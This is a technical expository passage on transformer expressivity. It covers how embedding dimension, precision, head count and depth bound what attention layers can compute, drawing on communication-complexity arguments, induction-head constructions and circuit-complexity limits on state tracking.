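With 12 layers, d = 768 and d_k = 64, this is 9,984 for one head per layer and about 8 × 10¹⁵ for 12 heads per layer. Random internal weights also work at these sizes, with probability 1. Any design that reproduces the target's attention patterns head by head needs at least H^(L/2) dimensions, which is about 3 million for 12 heads per layer. A different kind of design might need fewer.

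Liu and colleagues tested whether training can find a suitable embedding. In the two-hop task, the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token, take the token after it, and repeat the search from there. For the last token of a a b c c a b c a, the first search leads to b and the second to c, so the answer is c. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The models had three layers, two heads per layer and 1,024 embedding dimensions, exactly the number of dimensions in the formula. In the fixed models, training changed only the embedding and the final output matrix.

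| Components | Fixed 0/1 weights | Fixed random weights | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% |
| With residual sums | 53.8% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| With residual sums and layer normalisation | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

The theorem covers the first two rows, where the fixed models did poorly. They did well only with layer normalisation, and the proof doesn't work for its usual learned form. The fully trained attention-only model also failed, so the difficulty seems to be in training. The experiments show that a good embedding can make fixed random layers useful, but they don't confirm the mechanism in the proof.

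### Is one layer therefore enough?

A transformer with one layer of attention is universal if the sequence length is fixed, the width is unlimited and the numbers are precise enough. But an MLP with one hidden layer is also universal under such conditions if its input is all N tokens concatenated. Universality is therefore not specific to transformers, and it gives no reason to expect that a shallow transformer can be small.

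Adding layers would not help much with an arbitrary function, because the counting bound holds at every depth. Depth matters for functions with enough structure for a small network to approximate them. A theorem about all continuous functions gives no useful estimate of the network size these functions need.

A change in length can also require a new network. The weights in these constructions depend on the input length N, and the guaranteed gap between codes shrinks as the number of possible tokens and positions grows. A model that works on 1,000 tokens may need wider MLPs and more precise numbers to work on 2,000.

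Depth can make a large difference even at a fixed length. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes a function that two layers, each with one six-dimensional head, can approximate using a number of parameters proportional to at most 1/ε. The first layer finds the most relevant token for each token, and the second combines the results. A single layer has only one round of attention, so it cannot make these comparisons in two stages. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the searches in their tasks can be divided among heads in different layers, so that efficient approximation requires the total number of heads, L · H, to be at least D.

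## How large must the embedding dimension be?

The next layer receives only the d numbers stored at each position. These must represent the current token, any tokens that heads have retrieved, the position, and intermediate results. The layer that computed functions of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 kept all of this in separate coordinates and needed d = 52. Three tokens take 47 bits and a position among a million takes 20, so five 16-bit numbers could hold the same information. In general, d numbers of p bits hold at most dp bits, so dp must be at least the number of bits that later steps need from that position.

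Tightly packed information is hard to use, however, because attention heads and hidden units both begin with a linear map. If 16 bits each have their own coordinate, a hidden unit can read any one of them with a single weight. If the bits are instead stored as the binary digits of one number, the last digit changes 65,535 times as the number goes from 0 to 65,535, so an MLP needs about 65,000 hidden units to extract it.

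A single bit can take up two dimensions instead of one. Yang and colleagues point out that layer normalisation can change the values 0 and 1, but preserves a pair such as (+1, −1) for false and (−1, +1) for true, because both pairs have the same mean and variance.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

If each feature has its own coordinate, d dimensions can hold d features. But a space with d dimensions contains far more than d directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A model can assign each feature one of these directions, add that direction to the vector when the feature is present, and detect it later with a dot product.

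Random directions work well, just as random codes did for positions. Two of them typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all dot products between F random directions are smaller than μ if

d ≥ (2/μ²) · (2 log F + log(1/δ))

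The number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with d. For a million random directions with d = 4,096, there is a 99% chance that all these overlaps are below 0.126.

The overlaps add up when many features are present at once. Suppose the reading should be 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, so that an error below ½ is harmless. With overlaps of up to 0.126, the error is guaranteed to stay below ½ only if at most three features are active. Most combinations produce much smaller errors than the worst case, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With k active features, the typical error is about √(k/d). For k = 35 this is 0.09, and an error of ½ is unlikely even among a million readings. For k = 1,000 it is 0.49, which is too large for the readings to be useful.

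Garg and colleagues asked how large d must be if every combination of k active features has to work. The answer depends on how the model reads them:

- With any decoding method, on the order of k log(F/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a mostly zero vector from a few measurements.
- With one dot product per feature, on the order of k² log F dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(F/k) are necessary.

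For a million features with 100 active, k log(F/k) is about 920, while k² log F is about 138,000.

The lower bound comes from the F × F matrix of dot products between the directions used for reading and those used for writing. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others close to 0, and a theorem by Alon shows that such a matrix needs a high rank. But its rank is at most d, so if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k features interfere with the same other feature. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so activating them together makes the reading wrong.

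The bound still holds if the model writes a feature along one direction and reads it along another. It also holds for features that are either present or absent, so giving each reading a bias and an activation function doesn't help much. But the bound covers only the worst combination of features, and an MLP that combines many hidden units can decode in more complicated ways, so it doesn't limit how many features a trained model can use in ordinary text.

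Attention scores are dot products too, with keys in place of features. To retrieve one token, the query only has to match one key much better than the rest, so about log N dimensions are enough if the keys are random codes. Retrieving many tokens at once takes more dimensions. Communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together, gives a lower bound on how many.

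### The communication argument

Suppose Alice knows some of the input tokens and Bob knows the rest. Both know the transformer's weights and the final token, and Bob wants the output at the final position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, show how the two can simulate a layer of attention:

1. Both work out the query at the final position.
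2. Alice computes exp(score) for each of her tokens. She adds these up to get Z_A, and adds up the values weighted by them to get the vector A. Bob does the same with his tokens and gets Z_B and B.
3. The head's output is (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B). Alice therefore sends Bob A/Z_A, which has d entries, and log Z_A, which is one number. She rounds each number to 3p bits.
4. Bob combines the message with his own sums. The result is within 2^(−p) of the exact output, so the rounding does no harm in a model with p-bit numbers.
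5. They repeat this for every head. Bob then adds up the head outputs and applies the MLP himself.

Alice sends 3H(d + 1)p bits, which is on the order of Hdp, regardless of how many tokens she holds or how wide the MLP is. If a task requires her to send C bits, then Hdp must be at least proportional to C.

In the simplest such task, Alice has a string of n bits and Bob wants to know the bit at a position only he knows. If Alice sends fewer than n bits, two different strings must produce the same message. When Bob wants the bit at a position where those strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one. A layer that solves this task therefore needs Hdp proportional to n, which is also why a small one-layer transformer can't act as an induction head.

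*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies the argument to questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?", where the prompt lists everyone's mother and every mother's profession. With n people, the professions can take n log₂ n bits to describe. If H(d + 1)p is R bits less than this, a single layer answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions incorrectly.

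In a standard head, d in this formula is the length of the value vectors. The original transformer has eight heads with value vectors of length 64, which gives 8,320 bits at 16-bit precision. With 1,000 people the task needs 9,966 bits, so one such layer gets at least 5.5% of the answers wrong. A GPT-3 layer has 96 heads with value vectors of length 128, so the bound applies only above about 14,000 people. Descriptions of that many people would not fit into GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, but they would fit into the longest contexts today.

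Other tasks give similar bounds. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that for a one-layer transformer with about log N bits of precision to decide whether a graph is connected, find shortest paths or detect cycles, its number of heads times its embedding dimension must grow at least like N/log N. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the simulation to decoders with L layers, using L rounds of messages of Hdp bits.

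### Averaging q chosen tokens

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, used a task called sparse averaging to measure what a single attention head can retrieve. Every position holds a vector and a list of q positions, and must output the average of the vectors at the listed positions. If q = 2 and position 7 lists positions 2 and 5, then position 7 must output the average of the vectors at positions 2 and 5.

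One attention head can average the vectors at q listed positions with on the order of q log N dimensions, plus enough to hold one of those vectors. For a fixed error, the required precision grows only like log(q log N). Each position has a random code as its key, and an MLP before the attention step turns the list into a query. The query must give all q listed keys the same score and every other key a lower one, so that the softmax divides its weight almost equally among the listed positions.

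The MLP can compute a query that corrects for the overlaps between the q keys in a particular list. The sum of those keys would be a poor query, because the overlaps make the scores uneven. Adapting the query to each list explains why the dimension grows like q, rather than like q² as it does when fixed linear readings must work for every combination.

With unlimited precision, the factor log N disappears. One way to see this is to give position j the score

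−(j − t₁)² (j − t₂)² … (j − t_q)²

where t₁ to t_q are the listed positions. The score is 0 at those positions and −1 or lower everywhere else. It is a polynomial of degree 2q in j, so the keys only need to contain j, j², and so on up to j^(2q). For q = 1, this is the quadratic score that looks back a fixed number of tokens. The numbers quickly become enormous, however. With q = 5 and 1,000 positions, the largest entry is 10³⁰, which takes about 100 bits.

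For the lower bound, suppose Alice and Bob each have a set chosen from the same q items and want to know whether their sets overlap. By a classical theorem, they must exchange at least q bits. A head that solves sparse averaging would let them do it as follows:

1. The sequence has two positions for each item, followed by one final position.
2. For each item, Alice's list at the final position contains the item's first position if she has the item and its second position if she doesn't.
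3. Bob puts the value +1 at the first position of every item he has, and −1 at all other positions.
4. The average is −1 if the sets have nothing in common, and at least −1 + 2/q otherwise.

Alice only has to send the query at the final position, which takes dp bits, because Bob knows all the keys and values. So dp must be at least proportional to q for any head whose error is at most 1/(2q). The upper and lower bounds on d agree up to logarithmic factors. Using q heads that retrieve one token each would not reduce the total dimension, since together they also need about q log N dimensions.

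Sparse averaging gives another way to compute window functions. A single wide head can collect the whole window of w tokens, instead of using one head per earlier token. The model writes each token into one of w slots, chosen by the token's position modulo w, and the head averages over the window. No two tokens in the window share a slot, so the MLP can read them all. Sanford and colleagues use this to check whether the current number and two others nearby add up to a multiple of M, with a dimension proportional to the window length times log N.

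If the other two numbers can be anywhere in the sequence, Hdp must be at least proportional to N/log log N. Finding a single other number whose sum with the current one is a multiple of M takes only one head with three dimensions, because the head can compare the current number with each of the others separately.

### Trading dimension for precision

Since d and p appear in these bounds as a product, a larger d can sometimes make up for a smaller p. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) studied this tradeoff for checking whether two bit strings are equal. For every p, they constructed a one-layer transformer, with one head and a single value dimension, that compares strings of 2p − 1 bits using p-bit fixed-point numbers. They proved that no such transformer can do this with (p − 1)-bit numbers.

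The head uses the sum in the softmax numerator to compare the first halves of the strings and the sum in the denominator to compare the second halves. H heads with d value dimensions each have H(d + 1) such sums, so longer strings can be divided among them. The exact one-bit threshold depends on a special input format that repeats some bits and on a guarantee that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

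Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained models with two heads and d = 4, then rounded them to fewer bits. For these models H(d + 1) = 10, so exact comparison is impossible if the strings have more than 10p bits. The average accuracies over ten runs were:

| String length | 12 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 94% | 71% | 59% |
| 50 | 97% | 99% | 89% | 74% |
| 30 | 100% | 98% | 85% | 65% |
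| 15 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 72% |

They consider these results consistent with the theory, but the match is loose. At 8 bits, the bound rules out exact comparison of 100-bit strings, yet accuracy was 94%. At 4 bits, the bound allows exact comparison of 15-bit strings, yet accuracy was only 72%, where guessing gives 50%. A model can fail on a few pairs and still score well on average, and rounding can damage a trained model even when the bound doesn't rule out exact comparison. Lower precision clearly reduced accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that the communication bound was the cause.

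More dimensions can't always replace precision. With a constant number of bits of precision, a transformer can't compute parity on long strings even if the embedding dimension d grows polynomially. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* adds that the same limit applies if the model writes a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens before it answers.

### Heads with few dimensions

A head's dimension d_k is usually far smaller than the embedding dimension d. The attention scores depend on the matrix W_QᵀW_K, whose rank is at most d_k, so a token's vector can change in at least d − d_k directions without affecting how much attention the token receives. A head with d_k smaller than d therefore can't compute the ordinary dot product of two embedding vectors.

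This matters most when the vectors can vary freely in every direction. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) tested transformers on in-context regression, where the prompt contains example inputs with their outputs and the model must predict the output for a new input. Across a range of model sizes, the transformers failed unless d_k was nearly as large as the number of input dimensions.

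Small heads do much better when the vectors represent a finite list of tokens. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) considered n tokens, each with one target token that attention must find whenever both are in the context. With one-hot embeddings, a single head with about log n dimensions is enough. Each token's key is a random code, and its query is the code of its target.

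If the embedding has fewer than n dimensions, the token vectors overlap and the table of targets becomes harder to store. The table takes about n log n bits, and W_Q and W_K have 2d numbers for each key dimension. At fixed precision, the total number of key dimensions over all heads must therefore grow at least like

n log n / d

Adler's construction achieves this rate with n/d heads, each handling d of the tokens. The same design with one head needs n/d times as many key dimensions, because interference from all n tokens then accumulates in that head. So several small heads can be better than one large head even if each token has only one target. The construction takes the highest score from any head instead of using softmax. Adler's softmax version needs another factor of log n.

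In experiments without softmax, with n = 64 to 512 tokens and embedding dimension d = 16 to 64, the smallest sufficient number of key dimensions was about 1.19 · n log n / d. The best heads were small, with 5 to 24 dimensions each. If the same formula held for 50,000 tokens and d = 4,096, one target per token would take fewer than 250 key dimensions in total. Using several heads also helped in a complete transformer layer with GPT-2's token embeddings, a setup closer to a real model but still limited to one layer.

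### The output layer

A language model's final matrix produces V scores from only d numbers, so if we write the scores for many contexts as the rows of a matrix, that matrix has rank at most d. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, the model must get the next-token distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are.

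The limit mostly concerns distributions spread over many tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, as accurately as desired. For example, let the output vector of token number v be (v, v²). If the last layer produces (2ct, −c), token v gets the score

2ctv − cv² = ct² − c(v − t)²

Token t has the highest score, and its probability rises from 1/V at c = 0 to nearly 1 when c is large. A polynomial of degree 2k can likewise give k tokens any desired probabilities and leave almost nothing for the others, so 2k dimensions are enough. Like the quadratic position code, these constructions need very precise numbers.

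Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether the rank limit matters for real text. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted score matrices to the resulting distributions, using rank 2,560, the embedding dimension of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. These matrices fit the distributions far more closely than even the largest trained models did, so the rank limit explains little of the models' error on these contexts.

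The fit was an easier problem than the one the models solve, because each context's vector could take any value instead of having to be computed from the text. Pythia also made about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether such a good fit would be possible with many more contexts. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting in practice.

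A small d may do more harm during training. The gradient starts with one number for each token in the vocabulary, but only d numbers pass back through the output matrix. Godey and Artzi found that the part lost at this step had 95–99% of the gradient's length in five families of language models. That figure alone doesn't show how much useful information is lost, because projecting a random vector from 50,000 dimensions to 4,096 also removes a part with about 96% of its length.

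Their training experiments are more informative. One used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. Two dimensions are enough to express it, but models with d = 576 learned it worse as the vocabulary grew, and failed at 131,072 tokens with every learning rate tested. Larger vocabularies also meant fewer examples of each token, about 300 instead of 40,000, which may explain part of the failure.

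The other experiment compared eight models with about 2 billion parameters and the same 4,096-dimensional layers, but with the rank of the output matrix limited to different values from 32 to 4,096 (full rank). The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training data. Raising the rank helped less at higher ranks, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by only 0.55 points. Restricting the rank also reduces what a model can express, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect on training.

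## What can two or three layers do that one cannot?

A longer vector lets a single layer retrieve more, but the layer still attends only once. The attention score between positions i and j depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and in the first layer each vector contains only its own token and position. The first layer's score therefore can't take into account a third token that determines whether i should attend to j. When the model has to retrieve some information to determine where to attend next, it needs either a second layer or a single layer large enough to carry much of the sequence to one position, where the MLP can do the search.

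### The induction head

The best-known example is the induction head. If the current token is A, it finds the previous A and outputs the token that came after it. In the string A C A B D A, the correct output at the end is B. Two layers with one head each can do this, as Yang and colleagues show on a longer string:

1. In the first layer, each position looks back one place and stores its predecessor beside its own token.
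2. In the second layer, the last position uses its own token, A, as the query, and every position offers its stored predecessor as the key. Positions 2 and 4 match.
3. The head picks the later match, position 4, and copies the token there, which is B.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | C | A | B | D |
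| Matches the final A | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that this task requires no MLPs, no information about token identity in the first layer, and no information about token position in the second.

Eight dimensions are enough for any vocabulary if we number the tokens from 1 to V. The vector at position i starts as

(a, a², 1, i, i², 0, 0, 0)

where a is the number of the token at i. The first layer uses the quadratic position score to copy the previous token's a and a² into the first two empty slots, where we can call them b and b². The second layer uses the query (a, 1) and the key (2b, j/(2N) − b²), which give the score

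a² − (a − b)² + j/(2N)

Here b belongs to position j. Any match scores at least ½ more than any mismatch, and the last term favours the latest match. If the current token is new, nothing matches and the head copies a wrong token. With one more slot, the head can also copy b, and an MLP can then detect the mismatch. The number of dimensions stays fixed as the sequence grows, but the precision p must grow like log N.

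Trained models rely on the second layer in the same way. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of two-layer transformers dropped suddenly when induction heads formed, and accuracy then reached 99.99%. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while leaving the second layer's attention intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Why a single layer must be large

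Sanford and colleagues applied their communication argument to strings of the form

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₘ fₘ ?

Alice's m bits are f₁ to fₘ. Bob wants one of them, so he sets the e just before it to "?" and every other e to 0. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second, the string is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The final "?" appears only once earlier in the string, so the correct output is the bit after that earlier "?", which is Alice's second bit, 0.

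In a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's positions don't depend on where Bob puts the "?", so her message of 3H(d + 1)p bits must again be enough to recover all m bits. Since N = 2m + 1, a layer that solves the task needs

3H(d + 1)p ≥ (N − 1)/2

This holds even with only three different tokens. At 16-bit precision, the left side is 24,960 for a layer of the original transformer, so such a layer must fail on some sequence of about 50,000 tokens, however wide its MLP is. The bound takes effect at about 1.2 million tokens for a GPT-3 layer. Two layers with one head and eight dimensions each could handle both lengths with numbers of about 50 bits.

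### Estimating frequencies from the prompt

An induction head can also estimate probabilities. In the sequence A C A B D A, C followed the first A and B followed the second. Without the preference for later matches, average-hard attention divides its weight equally between positions 2 and 4, so the head returns half C and half B.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, studied the general version of this task, in which the model finds every earlier place where the last k tokens occurred in the same order and outputs how often each token came next. If every sequence has its own random next-token probabilities that depend on the last k tokens, the best possible prediction is a slightly smoothed version of these frequencies. The model must estimate these probabilities from the prompt, whereas Svete and Cotterell's n-gram models have theirs in the weights.

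The one-layer bound also applies to computing next-token frequencies. In the string with the question marks, the final "?" has appeared only once before, so the frequencies of the tokens that follow "?" reveal Bob's bit. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar bound for k = 3. With about log N bits of precision, the number of heads plus the embedding dimension must grow at least as fast as N/log N.

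Two layers are enough if the first has k heads. Each head copies one of the k preceding tokens, and the second layer's score is the number of these tokens that match the last k tokens of the prompt, position by position. A full match scores k and anything else scores at most k − 1.

With one head per layer, the model can collect the tokens by doubling its window in each layer and then match them in a final layer. For k = 7, three layers collect the latest eight tokens and a fourth matches them. Rajaraman and colleagues give the total number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up. This formula gives a single layer for k = 1, so it seems to leave out the matching layer.

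They also prove that models without MLPs or layer normalisation need about log₂ k layers if attention before the last layer depends only on position. If each layer also has only one head, two layers fail for k ≥ 4 and three fail for k ≥ 6. In a two-layer model they trained with k = 1, the first layer's attention hardly varied with the input, which supports the assumption about attention in the simplest case. The theorem rules out a final head that attends most strongly to exactly the full matches, but not other ways of computing the frequencies.

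### A whole context in one average

With MLPs and layer normalisation, three layers with one head each are enough for any k. One head can encode k tokens in a single average by giving them very different weights. Rajaraman and colleagues use powers of 2, but powers of 3 make the next step easier to follow. If each token gets three times the weight of the token after it, the pair A B becomes ¾ A + ¼ B, and B A becomes ¾ B + ¼ A.

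The model then has to find positions where the preceding tokens have the same code as the end of the prompt. A plain dot product can pick the wrong ones. If the prompt ends in A B, the possible contexts score as follows:

| Preceding tokens | Code (A, B) | Dot product with (¾, ¼) | Dot product at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | (¾, ¼) | 0.625 | 1 |
| A A | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| B A | (¼, ¾) | 0.375 | 0.6 |
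| B B | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.316 |

The context A A gives a larger dot product than the true match because its code is longer. Layer normalisation removes this advantage by rescaling all codes to the same length. The dot product then reaches its maximum only when two codes point in the same direction, and since the entries of every code add up to 1, such codes are equal.

Each position needs a key that encodes the k tokens before it and a query that encodes the latest k tokens, including its own. Rajaraman and colleagues compute one of these codes in each of the first two layers and compare them in the third. Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, point out that neither code depends on the other, so two layers are enough. Two heads in the first layer compute both codes at once, and one head in the second compares them.

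Their main result removes the extra head as well. The single first-layer head computes only the code v of the k preceding tokens, and the MLP derives the other code, u, from it. This works like moving a fixed-length window along a number in base 3, where we multiply by 3, drop the oldest digit and add a new one. With C = (3ᵏ − 1)/2,

u = 3v + (current token − 3ᵏ · oldest token) / C

where both tokens are one-hot vectors. For example, let k = 2, let the preceding tokens be A B and let the current token be C. Then v is ¾ A + ¼ B, and the formula gives ¾ B + ¼ C, which is the code for B C.

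To apply the formula, the MLP has to identify the oldest token from v alone. The oldest token has more weight than all the others together. If the MLP subtracts a suitable threshold from every entry of v and applies a ReLU, only the oldest token's entry remains positive, and layer normalisation rescales it to 1.

Ekbote and colleagues use three MLPs between the two attention steps, each with its own layer normalisation, or two if the model also normalises its queries and keys. A standard layer has one MLP, so "two layers" in their theorem means two attention steps. But if the model normalises queries and keys, one ordinary MLP can replace those two. The oldest token's entry in v is always more than twice as large as any other, so the two-unit trick from the running example can turn it into an exact 1 and the others into exact 0s. The rest of the formula is linear, and 4V hidden units are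 enough in total.

The construction's main drawback is the precision it requires. About log N + k bits per parameter are enough, but the score gap shrinks quickly as k grows. For k = 8, the unit-length codes for the contexts A A A A A A A B and A A A A A A A A have a dot product only about 0.00000005 below 1. By the earlier bound, soft attention at N = 1,024 would have to scale up its scores by a factor of about 200 million. The design with k heads keeps a gap of 1, so a factor of 9 is enough. The construction also uses one-hot tokens and an embedding dimension of 6V + 3, or about 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

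Rajaraman and colleagues trained models with one head per layer and came close to the optimal loss for k = 4 with two layers and k = 8 with three. Earlier experiments had suggested that the number of heads must grow with k. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model with k = 3. Its first layer's attention increased from the previous token to the one three places back and dropped to zero for tokens further back, much as in the construction.

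### The most mismatched pair

A second layer can also save parameters when the inputs are real-valued vectors. The function in *InfoFlow* takes N vectors of three numbers each and returns

F = min 2(1 + xₛ · xₜ)

where the minimum is over all pairs of positions s and t. For vectors of length 1, this is the squared length of xₛ + xₜ, so it is smallest for the pair that points in the most nearly opposite directions. Two layers with one six-dimensional head each find that pair as follows:

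1. In the first layer, each position attends to the vector that has the lowest dot product with its own and stores it in three spare coordinates.
2. The MLP computes the dot product of the two stored vectors, which is a sum of three products. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, it only has to approximate the square of a single number. For an error of ε, this takes a number of parameters proportional to at most 1/ε.
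3. In the second layer, a head at the final position attends to the lowest of these dot products.

Suppose four unit vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 100°, 170° and 250°. The first layer matches each vector with the one that gives the lowest dot product. This pairs 0° with 170°, at −0.985, and 100° with 250°, at −0.866. The second layer picks the lower value, −0.985, so F is about 0.03. For N vectors, the first layer runs N searches in parallel and the second runs one more, which together cover all N² pairs.

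In a single layer, the final position can only compare each vector with its own query, never two input vectors with each other. *InfoFlow* proves that the number of parameters must then grow at least like (1/ε)^q, with

q = (N − H − 1) / (H(d_k + 1) + 1) − 1

The proof uses sequences in which one vector points one way and all the others point almost exactly the opposite way, so F depends only on the vector most nearly opposite to the first. As in Yu and colleagues' bound on heads, two sequences with clearly different answers must then produce nearly identical head outputs. An MLP with bounded weights can tell these outputs apart only if it is very large.

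For 1,000 vectors and one head of six dimensions, q is about 124, so halving the error multiplies the lower bound by more than 10³⁷. But with eight heads of 64 dimensions, q is only 0.9, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer doing as well as two. With a million vectors and the same eight heads, q is about 1,900. The theorem therefore separates one layer from two only when the sequence is long compared with the total size of the heads.

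The second layer does not make up for missing heads. *InfoFlow* also reports experiments on sums of D such pair searches, with D from 2 to 6 and sequences of 64 vectors. Two-layer models with D heads in each layer reached a normalised error of about 10⁻⁵. Removing one head from either layer raised the error to between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

Searching for three vectors whose sum is as close to zero as possible was much harder. Two-layer models had an error above 0.85 at 16 vectors and approaching 1 beyond 32. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. Doubling the number of heads or the embedding dimension made almost no difference. *InfoFlow* predicts that no transformer of fixed size can do this task at every length, because the number of triples grows like N³ while attention compares only pairs. That prediction comes from a simplified model of how information moves between positions,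 and the experiments didn't include deeper transformers.

### Four tasks at three depths

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, designed four related tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how many attention layers each needs. The tasks test what Chen and Zou call memorisation, reasoning, generalisation and contextual generalisation.

| Ability | Example input | Correct output | Layers that suffice |
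|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | one of a fixed list of sequences | that sequence's own label | 1 |
| Reasoning | A = 1 B = 2 A = | 1 | 2 |
| Generalisation | A A B | the label shared by A A B, C C D and so on | 2 |
| Contextual generalisation | A A B = 1 C D D = 2 E E F = | 1 | 3 |

Their models have no MLPs and apply a ReLU to the attention scores instead of a softmax. Under these conditions, they prove that one layer fails at the reasoning and generalisation tasks with any number of heads. The reason is that the output at the last position is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a single earlier token and its position. Consider four inputs for the reasoning task:

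| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A = 1 B = 2 A = | 1 |
| B = 1 A = 2 B = | 1 |
| B = 1 A = 2 A = | 2 |
| A = 1 B = 2 B = | 2 |

The first two inputs together contain the same tokens in the same positions as the last two, so the outputs for each pair must have the same sum. But answer 1 should score higher than answer 2 for both of the first two inputs and lower for both of the last two, which is impossible if the sums are equal. The same argument applies to the generalisation task, because A A and B B together contain the same tokens in the same positions as A B and B A.

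This argument only holds without the MLP. In a full transformer layer, heads can copy the relevant tokens to the last position, and a large enough MLP can look up the answer for any fixed number of pairs. The communication bound still applies, so Hdp must grow with the number of pairs.

Chen and Zou solve the reasoning task with two layers of one head each. The first layer pairs each question with its answer, and the second finds the matching question, as in an induction head. For the generalisation task, the first layer records which positions hold the same token, and the second maps that pattern to its label. The three-layer construction for contextual generalisation combines the two methods.

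In one set of experiments, one-layer models learned the memorisation task but did no better than guessing on the reasoning, generalisation and contextual generalisation tasks. Two-layer models learned reasoning and generalisation but still did no better than guessing on contextual generalisation. Three-layer models learned that task, and four-layer models learned it faster.

They did not prove that contextual generalisation requires a third layer, and two layers are enough if the model has MLPs. The pattern of a short template is a window function, so the first layer can compute it. Its heads copy the template's tokens to the position of the answer, and its MLP checks which of them are equal, using V hidden units for each pair of tokens. The same heads and MLP compute the pattern of the last template at the final position. The second layer then matches the two patterns and copies the answer.

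## Which problems need more layers as the input grows?

Most of the tasks discussed so far need only a few layers, however long the sequence is. State tracking tasks, however, involve a chain of steps that grows with the input. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token describes a shuffle, such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 3". The model has to output the arrangement of the cups after every shuffle. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so the model has little to remember, but each arrangement depends on the one before it. About log₂ N layers are enough for N shuffles. A fixed number of layers is probably not enough as N grows, although the argument depends on an unproved assumption about circuits.

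### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit computes an answer from N input bits using logic gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every N and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of N. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.

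Threshold gates can compute the parity of N bits in two layers. The first layer has N gates, which test whether the input contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to N. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracting those of the even-numbered gates gives 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A single threshold gate in the second layer can evaluate this sum.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log N bits of precision can only solve problems in TC⁰. If the embedding dimension d is fixed, each vector holds c · log₂ N bits for some constant c. A circuit can therefore look up the MLP's output in a table with Nᶜ rows, and it can compute attention scores in the same way. Attention also adds up numbers from all N positions, which threshold gates can do at constant depth, so each layer takes a fixed number of levels of gates. *A Little Depth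 Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the TC⁰ limit still holds when d grows like a power of N, if a simple enough algorithm can compute the weights.

### Why five cups are hard

Barrington proved in 1986 that shuffles of five objects, such as cups, can evaluate logical formulas. Let P be the shuffle that moves cups between places in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, and let Q use the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. If we perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q, the cups move in the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. If we leave out either P or Q, along with its reversal, the other shuffle and its reversal cancel, and every cup ends where it started. So if we include P only when one bit is 1, and Q only when a second bit is 1, the cups move only when both bits are 1, which is logical AND.

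The result is again a cycle through all five places, so it can serve as P or Q in a longer sequence. A formula with gates nested k deep becomes a sequence of at most 4ᵏ shuffles, which is N² when k is log₂ N. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log N. If TC⁰ circuits could track five cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Most researchers think that TC⁰ circuits can't, but nobody has proved it.

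Following a single ball under the cups is just as hard as tracking all of them, because the whole sequence moves either every cup or none. The trick fails with four cups or fewer, because repeated nesting eventually produces only shuffles that leave every cup in place.

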